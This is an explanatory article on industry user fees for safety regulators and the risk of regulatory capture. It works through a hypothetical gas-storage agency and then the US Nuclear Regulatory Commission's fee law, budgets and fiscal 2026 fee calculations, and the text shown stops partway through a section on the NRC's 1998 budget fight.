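# Industry Fees for Hazard Regulators and the Risk of Regulatory Capture: Nuclear Power, Prescription Drugs and AI

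## What does it mean for a safety regulator to be paid by the industry it regulates?

A safety regulator is a government agency responsible for keeping the risks of dangerous products and technologies within tolerable limits. It writes rules, reviews applications, inspects sites, and can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. Taxpayers fund many such agencies, but others collect much of their budget from the companies they oversee. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget from license holders and applicants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Some recent laws and proposals would similarly have AI developers pay for their own regulators.

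Supporters of industry fees point out that a regulator needs people who understand the technology, and that legislatures are often unwilling to spend enough tax money to hire them. Opponents worry that an agency will come to favor the companies that pay its salaries. Both could be right about the same agency, and which effect is larger depends a lot on the details of the fee rules.

### Fees and appropriations

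Suppose a country has ten companies that store explosive gas, and an agency, the Gas Storage Office, that licenses and inspects them. The Office costs $100 million a year to run. A user fee is any charge a regulated company pays to the Office that helps fund the Office's work.

User fees come in two main forms. A service fee is a charge for one specific piece of work. If Company A applies to build a new tank and the Office's engineers spend 2,000 hours on the application at $300 an hour, the Office bills Company A $600,000. An annual fee, which some laws call an assessment, is charged to every license holder. It covers costs the Office can't trace to one company, such as writing rules, training inspectors and planning for emergencies. If service fees bring in $30 million over the year, the annual fee must cover the remaining $70 million, or $7 million per company.

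Fee recovery is a legal duty to collect a set share of the budget from the regulated companies. If the Office had a budget of $100 million and a duty to recover 90 percent, it would have to collect $90 million, and taxpayers would supply the other $10 million. An appropriation is money or spending authority that the legislature grants to an agency. The legislature can appropriate $100 million and, in the same law, order the Office to recover all of it. The companies then fund the whole budget, but the legislature still decides how large it is.

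The usual justification for fees starts from who benefits. According to *Federal User Fees* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), fees can relieve taxpayers of the cost of activities that benefit identifiable users beyond what the public normally receives. Where the public benefits as well, the same reasoning supports splitting the cost between users and taxpayers. GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) gives the example of drug review, where manufacturers' fees cover part of the cost and general revenue covers the rest. Safety regulation fits this reasoning a little awkwardly, since the company gets a license but most of the protection goes to its neighbors. One can still defend charging the company the full amount because its operations create the hazard. This argument, based on who causes the cost, supports a larger industry share than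 the argument from benefits does.

### Who supplies the money and who controls it

Industry funds the Gas Storage Office, but an observer can infer very little from that about who controls it. An observer learns more by asking who pays, who sets the total, what the agency may spend the money on, and who can stop the funding.

Only the question of who pays concerns the source of the money. Two agencies with identical payers can have completely different answers to the other questions. The total matters because it limits what the agency can do. GAO's *Federal User Fees*, a 2015 report on regulatory fees, notes that the amount set can determine the level of regulatory activity. If the Office may charge each company only $8 million, it has $80 million in total and will inspect less often than it would with $100 million, whatever the statute requires of inspectors.

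GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) identified six design decisions through which Congress balances its own control against an agency's flexibility, and used spending limits as an illustration. A narrow list of permitted activities gives Congress more control, but it makes it harder for the agency to move money when needs change and may raise administrative costs. If the Office could spend fees only on application reviews, it could not use them for pet projects, but it also could not use them to pay for extra inspectors needed suddenly after an explosion.

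A legislature can stop the money by declining to renew the fee law, payers can stop it by persuading the legislature not to renew, and a single payer can stop it by closing or moving elsewhere. The form of funding also affects who holds power within the legislature. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* notes that a general change from fees to annual appropriations would likely shift responsibilities between the authorizing committees, which write the laws that set up programs, and the appropriations committees, which grant money.

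An industry can fund its regulator entirely without controlling it. It can also have considerable control over a tax-funded regulator if its allies in the legislature cut the agency's budget whenever inspectors are stricter than the industry wants.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry steadily turns its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The idea predates PDUFA by decades, and its early theorists had mechanisms other than fees in mind.

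The political scientist Marver Bernstein described capture as part of a regulatory commission's life cycle. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he argued that a young commission has a mission and an attentive public, but as it ages and the public loses interest, it comes to share the industry's views. Weingast (1978), a Caltech thesis, tested this theory against the way Congress set agency budgets and tentatively rejected it. In Weingast's own model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on the issue, and a captured agency can recover if voters become interested again.

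The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the state designs and operates that regulation "primarily for [the industry's] benefit." In his account, industries want subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, curbs on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. In return, they give political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Carrigan and Coglianese remark in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that readers may be surprised that the phrase "regulatory capture" never occurs in the article, because it has become so identified with capture.

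The payments Stigler describes differ from user fees because a campaign contribution is voluntary, and the donor can withhold it from a politician who disappoints. A compulsory fee that stays the same whatever the agency decides buys no influence. In Stigler's terms, then, the worry about fees is whether the payer can vary the payment or threaten to. To get a different Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the agency that regulated the railroads, Stigler proposed changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. A fee design can be seen as a good or bad way to meet the second of these demands.

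Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking for who gained. Later scholars have objected to this method in particular. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that it makes capture far too easy to find, because practically every rule leaves somebody better off. Their definition is close to the one above, and it insists that the shift come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself." From it they derive three things that a claim of capture ought to supply:

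- a model of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The model of the public interest is harder to supply for safety regulators than it looks, because firms and the public both want to avoid disaster but can disagree about how much to spend on avoiding it. Bernstein observed in *The Regulatory Process*, a 1961 article, that where the purpose is public health and safety, the agency's idea of the public interest tends to converge with the firm's business interest, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. But suppose a gas company worth $200 million has a tank that could do $2 billion of damage, and a $5 million valve would cut the chance of an explosion by one percentage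 point. The company can lose at most $200 million, so the valve saves it $2 million in expectation and it would rather not buy it. The public's expected saving is $20 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. A rule requiring the valve is a fair model of the public interest, and critics can challenge it by disputing the numbers. Where nobody can estimate such numbers, a statute can serve as the model. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, that one could measure the public interest by the laws Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

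Suppose the Office then drops the valve rule. If it did so because Company A sent in test data showing that the valve freezes shut in winter, and the Office checked the data and agreed, that is ordinary influence, and the public is better off. If it did so because it had two engineers and forty rules to write, it lacked capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money and time for its work. Neither is capture. The case is harder to classify if the industry lobbied to keep the Office at two engineers. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for organized firms making regulation weaker than the law or the public interest intended, and deliberately keeping the agency short of staff would qualify. The same shortage of engineers can therefore be capture or neglect, depending on who caused it and why.

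Proof of capture is rare. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because with age it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with an interest in the matter predicted. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler noted had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even in that case, they find the evidence of industry action and intent elusive.

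### Three fee designs

The Gas Storage Office has a $100 million budget and ten equal payers, each paying $10 million a year in service and annual fees combined. Under that standard, the consequences of this arrangement depend on how the total responds when something changes.

Under a **fixed total**, the legislature sets the budget at $100 million and the Office divides it among the license holders. The NRC's rules are the closest real example. If one of the ten companies closes, the other nine pay $11.1 million each, and if only five remain, they pay $20 million each. The Office's income is the same whether it approves a new site, refuses one or shuts one down, so it has no financial reason to be lenient. Hourly billing does not change this, because extra hours on Company A's application raise service fees but lower everyone's annual fee, and the Office still collects $100 million.

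The companies benefit from a smaller budget. Each saves ten cents for every dollar the legislature cuts, so a $20 million cut saves each of them $2 million a year. This gives them good reason to expose waste at the Office and equally good reason to describe useful inspections as waste. They also have a small financial interest in keeping one another in business, because each closure costs every remaining company $1.1 million, though the extra sales from losing a competitor may be worth more than that.

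The Office's funding is vulnerable to a shrinking fee base, the set of companies or licenses over which it spreads its costs. Suppose one of the nine remaining companies makes $11 million a year before fees. It could pay a $10 million fee, but it closes when the fee reaches $11.1 million. The other eight then owe $12.5 million each, which may force another to close. A legislature can stop this spiral by capping fees or adding tax money, but then taxpayers are again funding part of the budget, and the annual argument over how much they should contribute resumes.

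Under a **renegotiated total**, the Office and the companies' representatives agree every five years on a sum and on what the Office will do in return, and the legislature enacts the result. The FDA sets out its side of such an agreement with the drug industry in a commitment letter. Suppose the companies pay $100 million a year and the Office agrees to decide 90% of applications within twelve months. If one company leaves mid-term and the law holds the total steady, the other nine pay $11.1 million each, as in the earlier example. At renewal, however, the companies have a say in whether the Office gets $500 million for the next five years.

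Under this design, the companies that pay may want a larger regulator. A company whose new tank would earn $1 million a week gains $26 million from a decision six months sooner, more than twice its annual fee. Where total fees are fixed, companies might want faster decisions just as much, but they cannot tie extra money to them. Here they can, so their fees can pay for more capacity, of a kind they choose.

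The Office has a stronger reason to keep the promises it has made than to do its other work well. Suppose it spends $60 million on reviews and $40 million on inspections, and the reviews are running late. It can keep every promise by moving $5 million from inspections to reviews, which cuts inspection spending by an eighth. This can happen without any company asking for a favor or any official granting one. The legislature could ring-fence the inspection money or add inspection targets to the agreement, if someone in the negotiations asks for it. Renewal also creates opportunities for two of the mechanisms that Carpenter and Moss list. The threat of retaliation deters regulators who would otherwise follow the public interest, and in cultural capture, repeated dealings with an industry lead officials to think as the industry does.

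The law sets the fee at $10 million per company, and the Office depends on these fees. If one of the ten companies leaves, the others still pay the same amount, so the Office's income drops from $100 million to $90 million. Suppose $60 million of its costs are fixed and each site takes another $4 million to supervise. The Office then loses $10 million in fees but saves only $4 million, leaving it $6 million short. An eleventh company would bring a $6 million surplus. The Office therefore always has a financial reason to license a company and to avoid closing one.

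The payers gain corresponding leverage, especially if they can switch regulators. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. An agency funded by per-payer fees loses income to a softer rival each time a payer does this. However, the companies have little reason to lobby against the Office's total budget, since cutting it would not lower their fees unless the legislature also changed the rate.

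Assuming equal payers often understates these effects. Payer concentration is the share of a regulator's income that comes from its largest payers. Suppose one gas company pays $40 million and the other nine pay $6.7 million each. Under per-payer income, the Office would lose 40 percent of its budget if the large company left, and its staff would know this. Under a fixed total, the departure would not directly reduce the Office's income, but the remaining bills would rise by two-thirds, to $11.1 million, and the companies would complain to the legislature. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can invest more in campaigns for legislation, because fewer of its members can ride free on the efforts of others. If so, concentration would also help the payers under a fixed total, by strengthening those campaigns.

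### Capacity or favor

Incentives like these establish a motive, but Carpenter and Moss insist that motive is no substitute for evidence of action. Suppose fees raise the Office's budget from $60 million to $100 million and the average review time falls from twenty months to twelve. Reviews may be faster because the Office has more engineers, or because it has stopped asking hard questions. Both explanations predict faster reviews, so the speed alone can't show which is right.

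Other observations could distinguish fees that built capacity from fees that bought favor. If fees built capacity, reviews should speed up after the Office hires engineers, the Office should refuse applications of a given quality about as often as before, and sites approved after the change should be no more dangerous than those approved earlier. If fees bought favor, refusals should fall with no improvement in the applications, large payers should get better treatment than small ones with similar tanks, and decisions should soften as renewal approaches. Carpenter and Moss would also want some record of companies pressing for the softer treatment. If reviews got faster while inspections declined, neither explanation would fit neatly. The fees would have bought capacity for the payers' priorities, which could be harmful even if the standard for approval stayed the same.

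Counting accidents is the most direct test of whether standards held, but it is nearly useless for rare disasters. If each of the ten sites has a 1 percent chance of an explosion per year, the chance of seeing none over ten years is about 37 percent. If the annual risk is doubled, the chance of seeing none is still about 13 percent, so a decade without an explosion is weak evidence that standards held. Regulators of products with millions of users have far better data, while regulators of rare catastrophes have to rely on evidence such as inspection findings, near misses and the technical quality of reviews, all of which the agency helps to produce.

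On any measure, a before-and-after comparison of the Office combines the effects of getting more money and getting it from a new source. Comparing the Office with a tax-funded regulator can separate them. If a similar agency for chemical plants received the same increase from taxpayers and cut its reviews from twenty months to thirteen, the extra money would seem to account for about seven of the eight months the Office saved, and its source may have contributed to the other one. The same subtraction works for refusals and inspections. A tax-funded agency whose budget stayed flat is also a useful comparison, because the country might have had a regulator like that without the fees. Without any tax-funded cases, it would be easy to blame fees for faults that tax-funded agencies share. For example, the commission that Olney expected to come round to the railroads was funded by appropriations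 from Congress.

Such comparisons are rough because legislatures do not pass fee laws at random. They tend to pass them when a backlog has become a scandal or an industry has asked for them, and either could affect the results. Carpenter and Moss accept that experiments like those used in medicine are mostly impossible here, and ask scholars to qualify their causal claims accordingly. Scholars have generally been less careful than that. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter cite Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that empirical research on capture "has not been systematic," and treat the weakness as long-standing.

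The comparison also affects what to do if the favors are real. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. Suppose the fee-funded Office prevents $500 million of damage a year, costs $100 million, and does its payers favors that cost the public $50 million, for a net benefit of $350 million. A tax-funded Office that the legislature keeps at $60 million, and that prevents $300 million of damage and does no favors, has a net benefit of $240 million. On those numbers, the country should keep the fees and try to stop the favors. If the favors cost $200 million, the fee-funded Office's net benefit would fall to $200 million, and the country should return to taxes.

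## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charge for its work?

The NRC's fees follow the fixed-total design, except that taxpayers cover certain items. The split between service fees and annual fees arose from a legal dispute over whether an agency may charge an industry for work that mainly protects other people.

### The line between a fee and a tax

In the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, Congress declared that services which federal agencies perform for particular people should be "self-sustaining to the full extent possible." It let the head of each agency set fair fees, taking into account the government's cost, the value to the recipient and "public policy or interest served." The House committee behind the provision worried that the government was not getting a full return on services to special beneficiaries, and thought new or higher fees might raise about $50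 million more. Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall later noted that an earlier report had disclaimed any plan to make regulated parties cover the cost of regulation in general.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went further and tried to recover the full cost of regulating cable television. It estimated that cost at $1,145,400 a year and charged cable systems 30 cents per subscriber, which would bring in almost exactly that sum. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider the fee. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that a fee goes with a voluntary act, such as applying for a license, and pays for a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share. A tax doesn't have to match benefits, and levying taxes is Congress's job. Cable companies may have benefited from the FCC's oversight, but so did the public,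 "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure, which we refuse to assume." By billing the companies for the full cost, the FCC was therefore also charging them for protecting the public.

Douglas did not decide whether Congress could give an agency the power to tax. Instead, he read the 1952 Act narrowly, as basing the fee on the value to the recipient. In a companion case, *FPC v. New England Power Co* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed charges only to an identifiable recipient, for a measurable amount of service that gives that recipient a special benefit.

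Under this test, a safety regulator can charge for only some of its work. The NRC could bill a utility for inspecting its reactor, but it could not bill anyone for researching how reactors fail or writing a rule that applied to all reactors, because no single utility had received the service.

### How the annual fee began

In the Consolidated Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1985, which became law in April 1986, Congress directed the NRC to collect up to 33 percent of its budget from licensees through fees "reasonably related" to its regulatory services. The NRC charged every reactor $950,000 for fiscal 1987 and refunded more than $100,000 per reactor after the year ended.

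Florida Power & Light and other utilities sued, arguing that the NRC could still charge only for services it had performed for a particular licensee. According to the Justice Department's memorandum in *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States* (1988), the appeals court rejected this reading because it would have left the new law adding nothing to the 1952 Act, when Congress had plainly meant it to do more. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. He thought the NRC had to make some assessment of which licensees benefited from its work, and by how much, and that a flat charge made no attempt to do so.

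The constitutional question reached the Supreme Court in a case about pipelines. The same 1985 law made pipeline operators pay for federal pipeline safety programs, and Mid-America Pipeline paid its $53,023.52 under protest. It argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress could not delegate its taxing power so freely. In *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), the Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Congress may let an agency recover from an industry the cost of work that benefits the public, provided Congress makes that intention clear and gives the agency the usual kind of guidance. Limits on the agency's discretion helped the government's case, since the Secretary of Transportation could spend the money only on the pipeline safety programs and could not collect more than 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for them.

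The Los Angeles Times headline *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* overstated the ruling. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor declined to decide whether the pipeline charges were fees or taxes, because she thought the same constitutional standard applied either way.

The NRC still follows this division. Its service fees fall under the 1952 Act and need an identifiable recipient, while its annual fees don't need one because Congress explicitly ordered them. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 put the two charges in separate subsections (U.S. Code, *42 USC 2214*).

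### From a third of the budget to "approximately 100 percent"

Congress raised the industry's share of the NRC's budget from 33 to 45 percent for fiscal 1988 through 1990. Early in 1990 the NRC sent Congress draft legislation to raise it to about 100 percent, as the President had requested, and the 1990 Act made that change starting in fiscal 1991. When the NRC published its reactor fees in August 1990, it assumed it would collect $157 million, a third of a $475 million budget. By November it was required to recover the whole budget, except for money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which pays for disposing of spent reactor fuel.

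In 1992 Congress told the NRC to review its annual-charge policy and ask the public whether it needed changing, as the NRC (1994) reported to the Senate. The share that the NRC had to recover through fees had fallen to about 98 percent in the fee rule it issued for fiscal 2001 (NRC, 2001), and to about 90 percent in its *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for FY 2006* (2006). The statute also set a final year for annual charges until a 2005 act removed that provision, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Since then the NRC's fee authority has not needed periodic renewal.

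The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) restored the 100 percent figure but applied it to a different base. The 90 percent rule had reduced the amount recovered by a flat percentage. Under NEIMA, taxpayers fund a list of activities that Congress excludes from fees, and the NRC must recover approximately all of the remaining budget "to the maximum extent practicable." The NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) was the first fee rule under this system.

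Taxpayers covered a larger share of the NRC's budget in fiscal 2026, under the 100 percent rule, than in fiscal 2015, under the 90 percent rule. In fiscal 2015 the NRC received $1,015.3 million and had to recover $895.5 million through fees, which left taxpayers with 11.8 percent of the budget. In fiscal 2026 their share was 15.7 percent. The costs excluded from fee recovery had grown to more than the 10 percent that the old rule exempted, partly because Congress added exclusions in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors.

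### The fiscal 2026 calculation

In its final fee rule for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026), the NRC (2026) calculated its fees from its budget as follows.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Budget enacted by Congress | 971.5 |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 |
| Amount to recover | 818.9 |
| Less expected service fees | −188.2 |
| Balance for annual fees | 630.7 |
| Adjustment for late payments | −0.1 |
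| Annual fees | 630.6 |

Service fees and annual fees total $818.8 million, about 84 percent of the budget. The late-payment adjustment accounts for bills that the NRC sends in one year and companies pay in another.

The NRC has to use service fees first and cover the balance with annual fees, so annual fees rise when billable work falls. In 2026, the NRC expected $17.2 million less in service fees than the year before, partly because of quicker reviews of license renewals, the end of its work on a small reactor design from NuScale, and a government shutdown. Its budget still rose by $27.4 million, and annual fees had to bring in $27.2 million more.

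### Who sets the total

Congress sets the NRC's budget after the agency submits a request. For fiscal 2026, Congress enacted the $971.5 million that the NRC requested, according to the NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers*. The budget became law on January 23, 2026. The NRC published its proposed fees on March 12, took comments until April 13, and received ten submissions.

Several commenters objected to the size of the budget, and several asked the NRC to use money left over from earlier years to reduce annual fees. The NRC replied that leftover money lowers fees only if Congress directs its use and cuts the current year's budget to match, and it made no changes in response. By then, the law already required the NRC to charge the companies these fees.

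Licensees can lobby Congress over the budget like anyone else, and they can comment on how the NRC divides the cost, which it must do "fairly and equitably." Unlike drug companies, which bargain with the FDA, they don't formally negotiate the total. Their main protection is the limits that Congress wrote into the 2019 Act. One limit, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, holds corporate support (overhead) to 28 percent of the budget request from fiscal 2025 onward, "to the maximum extent practicable." Another caps the annual fee for an operating reactor.

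### What taxpayers still pay for

Half of the excluded $152.6 million, or $76.4 million, goes to "fee-relief activities," which the Commission selects. Most of them are services to people who pay the NRC little or nothing. For example, the NRC spends $24.9 million overseeing and supporting Agreement States, which have taken over regulating most radioactive materials within their borders and license the companies that use them. Another $13.7 million covers the fee exemption for nonprofit educational institutions, and $10.4 million covers discounts for small businesses. Because the total the NRC must collect is fixed, without the exclusion other fee payers, mainly reactor owners, would have to cover these discounts.

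Fee relief also subsidizes classes of licensee that have become too small to cover their own regulatory costs. Apart from the Department of Energy, the NRC has only one uranium recovery licensee left, because most of the others are in Agreement States. That company's annual fee was $50,300 in 2026, while taxpayers contributed $6.9 million to a category that covers the uranium recovery program and some unregistered licensees. Only two of the 29 operating research and other non-power facilities pay annual fees, and the NRC increased that group's relief in 2026 to keep the two fees stable, at $98,200 each.

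Some of the remaining exclusions cover government work that has little to do with licensees: $14.4 million for general homeland security, $1.0 million for certain radioactive waste, and $1.6 million for inspector general services to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate agency. Another $20.6 million is for international work on nuclear exports and innovation, which Congress excluded in the ADVANCE Act.

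The last $38.6 million is a subsidy for new kinds of reactor. It covers $19.2 million for writing the rules that advanced designs will need, an exclusion due to end on January 1, 2031, and $19.4 million for overhead that the NRC no longer charges to advanced-reactor applicants. If licensees had to pay this, the owners of today's reactors would be funding companies that may compete with them. One commenter on the 2026 rule urged the NRC to keep the cost of the applicants' discount out of existing licensees' annual fees, and the NRC answered that the statute already excludes it.

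### An operating reactor's annual fee

The NRC sorts its licensees into fee classes and works out what each class costs to regulate, which goes some way toward meeting Judge Starr's objection. The class for operating power reactors had a budget of $682.4 million in 2026. The calculation then runs like this:

- The NRC subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to collect from the class in service fees, leaving $523.8 million.
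- It adds $0.9 million for the class's share of general work on transporting radioactive material and $3.0 million for low-level waste, and takes off $0.1 million for billing adjustments. The result is $527.6 million.
- It divides that equally among 95 reactors, for an annual fee of $5,554,000 each.

Each reactor also owes $325,000 toward regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning, which brings the total annual fee to $5,879,000 per reactor. Small modular reactors would pay on a sliding scale, but none were operating. Starr's complaint still applies within the class, since a troublesome plant pays the same annual fee as an exemplary one, though it pays more in service fees because its extra inspections take more hours.

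Reactors supply about 84 percent of the NRC's fee income, counting both kinds of fee. The NRC therefore relies heavily on one industry but little on any single plant. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the $527.6 million stayed the same, each of the others would owe about $59,000 more, an increase of 1.1 percent. The Gas Storage Office's ten payers faced an increase ten times as large. The number of reactors has been rising. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating class in 2026, and two other closed plants may follow.

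A shrinking fee base affects smaller licensees more sharply. When Connecticut became an Agreement State at the end of fiscal 2025, the number of materials licensees paying the NRC fell from about 2,300 to 2,200. Fees rose in every category for those that remained, and the NRC cites Connecticut's departure as one of the main reasons. A typical industrial radiographer's annual fee rose from $31,700 to $34,300.

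The statutory cap limits the reactor fee to its fiscal 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. In 2026 the cap was $6,537,000, which was $983,000 more than the actual fee. With the same costs, the fee would exceed the cap only if the number of reactors fell to 80. The NRC would then have to get the difference from taxpayers or other licensees, or spend less. The cap protects reactor owners from the spiral of closures and rising fees described earlier, but it does very little to restrain the NRC's budget in an ordinary year.

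### The hourly rates and the bill for one review

The NRC's full rate, which it calls the professional hourly rate, is $337 for fiscal 2026, up from $318. This is the average cost of an hour of direct work, such as reviews and inspections. The NRC adds up the salaries and benefits of the staff who do that work ($361.3 million), the supervisors, assistants and travel that support them ($115.3 million), and agency-wide costs such as computing, rent and the inspector general ($312.3 million). It divides the total, $788.9 million, by the 2,343,090 hours that direct staff will spend on that work.

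The hours come from staff time records. A federal work year is 2,087 hours. Between 2022 and 2024, NRC staff in the relevant programs spent about 71 percent of their hours on direct work and the rest on leave, training and administration. This gives 1,481 productive hours per person per year, which the NRC multiplies by 1,582.1 full-time staff.

About $154 of the $337 hourly rate pays for the reviewer, $49 for direct support and $133 for the agency's overhead. Because the rate includes overhead, it can rise even when the NRC spends less. The costs in the calculation fell by 3.3 percent in 2026, but the hours they are spread over fell by 8.7 percent, mainly because staff left under the Deferred Resignation Program, a federal offer that let employees resign and stay on the payroll for some months. Agency-wide costs hardly changed, so the share charged to each remaining hour rose.

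Under the ADVANCE Act, advanced-reactor applicants pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, up from $148. The NRC calculates this rate using only the salaries and benefits of direct staff in the reactor safety program, $282.8 million, divided by 1,831,405 hours. The reduced rate also applies to certain work that the NRC does before a company files its application.

Suppose a review takes 30,000 staff hours. The bill at each rate would be:

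| Rate | Staff bill |
|---|---|
| Full rate, fiscal 2025 ($318) | $9.54 million |
| Full rate, fiscal 2026 ($337) | $10.11 million |
| Reduced rate, fiscal 2025 rule ($148) | $4.44 million |
| Reduced rate, fiscal 2026 ($154) | $4.62 million |

The NRC generally bills separately for outside contractors who work on a review. With $1 million of contractor work, the same review in 2026 would cost an applicant $11.11 million at the full rate and $5.62 million at the reduced rate. Taxpayers cover the $5.49 million difference through the exclusion for overhead.

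### Caps on service fees

Because the NRC bills by the hour, a slow review can cost the applicant more. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission." Section 5(a) calls for fixed deadlines for the NRC's decisions, enforced by fixed caps on service fees. The NRC included the caps in its 2026 fee rule, effective October 1, 2026, and left the deadlines for a later rule.

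Each category of application has its own fee cap, equal to a set number of staff hours times the hourly rate, plus contractor costs. The NRC can set a lower cap for a particular application after seeing how complex the application is. The cap covers work from the day the NRC accepts a complete application until its final decision. The NRC may raise it only for "applicant failure," meaning conduct that a diligent applicant could have avoided, that the NRC did not cause, and that substantially delays the review or adds substantially to its cost. A government shutdown doesn't count as applicant failure.

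Suppose the NRC caps the 30,000-hour review at $10.11 million, but the work takes 34,000 hours because of an unexpected question about the reactor's cooling system. The extra 4,000 hours cost $1.35 million at the full rate. The applicant would have paid this before the caps but no longer will, and the NRC has promised not to add it to anyone's annual fee. The NRC says it will continue the review and can deal with the overrun through the 2019 Act, including the Commission's power to name fee-relief activities. In practice, it seems that taxpayers would pay.

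Some commenters thought the caps would make staff reluctant to take on work that might exceed them and would tempt applicants to delay. The NRC rejected both predictions. It expects the caps to push staff to find the important safety issues early and keep reviews focused on them. Both sides assume the caps will put pressure on reviewers, but they disagree about whether that pressure will reduce waste or lead reviewers to ask fewer questions. The caps are too new for there to be any evidence.

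The NRC based the caps on the cost of past reviews, after removing outliers such as reviews in which the applicant was not reasonably diligent. It then allowed for efficiencies that it expects but has not yet fully achieved. If it doesn't achieve them, ordinary reviews will exceed the caps. The NRC plans to update the dollar amounts every year as hourly rates change and to re-examine the underlying hours every two years. Once it sets the deadlines, it will also stop charging an applicant when the deadline passes, even if the bill is still below the cap, unless the applicant caused the delay.

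## Has fee funding strengthened or weakened the nuclear regulator?

Licensees have paid for most of the NRC's budget since fiscal 1991, long enough for effects to show. If fees strengthened the agency, its budget should have held up better once it stopped competing with other programs for tax money. If fees weakened it, licensees should have cited their bills as a reason to shrink it, or the staff should have been more lenient with the companies funding the agency.

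### Budgets and staff since the 1970s

In the 1970s taxpayers covered most of the NRC's costs. For fiscal 1977 Congress authorized $24.9 million more than the $249.4 million requested, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3107* (1976). The table compares that year with later ones. Its inflation-adjusted figures use the consumer price index and are rounded to the nearest $50 million.

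| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2025 prices ($ billion) | Share due from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 274 (authorized) | 1.50 | small |
| 1991 | 475 (planned) | 1.15 | about 100% |
| 1998 | 473 | 0.95 | about 100% |
| 2015 | 1,015 | 1.40 | about 90% |
| 2020 | 908 (requested, salaries and expenses) | 1.15 | about 90% |
| 2026 | 972 | 0.95 | about 84% |

The NRC's budget began shrinking under taxpayer funding and shrank faster under fees. It lost roughly a fifth of its real value in the fourteen years before full fee recovery and nearly another fifth in the seven years after. In *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues* (1998), the Commission told the Senate that its 1998 budget was the lowest in real terms in its 23-year history, and that its research budget had shrunk by about 80 percent over 17 years. The total budget then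 grew by nearly half in real terms by 2015, with licensees still paying about nine-tenths of it, but has since fallen back to its 1998 value.

Staff numbers also rose and then fell. The NRC had 2,934 employees in June 1998 and close to 4,000 around 2010. By 2019 it was asking Congress for 2,999 full-time posts, RadWaste Monitor reported.

Reactor numbers changed too slowly to explain these budget swings. The country had far fewer operating reactors in 1977 than in 1991, yet the 1977 budget was worth more, partly because the NRC was licensing so many plants under construction. Operating reactors then declined from 109 in the 1990s to 104 in 1998 and 95 in 2026. The number of reactors that Congress expected explains the swings better. Ahead of the "nuclear renaissance" of the early 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026),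 a group that advocates NRC reform, to handle a wave of applications that never came.

Fees may have made that increase easier to pass, since taxpayers were covering only about a tenth of the budget. That would be a gain in capacity, but the effect of fees is hard to separate from that of Congress's enthusiasm for new reactors. The 1990 Act offers a cleaner test than most fee laws because it changed who paid while leaving the budget about the same size. A researcher could compare the NRC's enforcement before and after the Act with that of a tax-funded safety agency over the same years. Most of the existing evidence comes from GAO audits, Inspector General inquiries and congressional hearings, which were conducted to answer other questions. They can show whether fees came up in a particular case, but they don't isolate the effect of fees on the NRC's behavior.

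### The budget threat of 1998

In June 1998 the Senate subcommittee that drafts the NRC's appropriation, chaired by Pete Domenici of New Mexico, proposed cutting it by $90 million, about a fifth. The cut would have eliminated 700 of roughly 3,000 jobs over two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999*. Mother Jones' *Senator Strangelove* (1999) reported that Domenici was worried that the NRC's regulations were too stringent.

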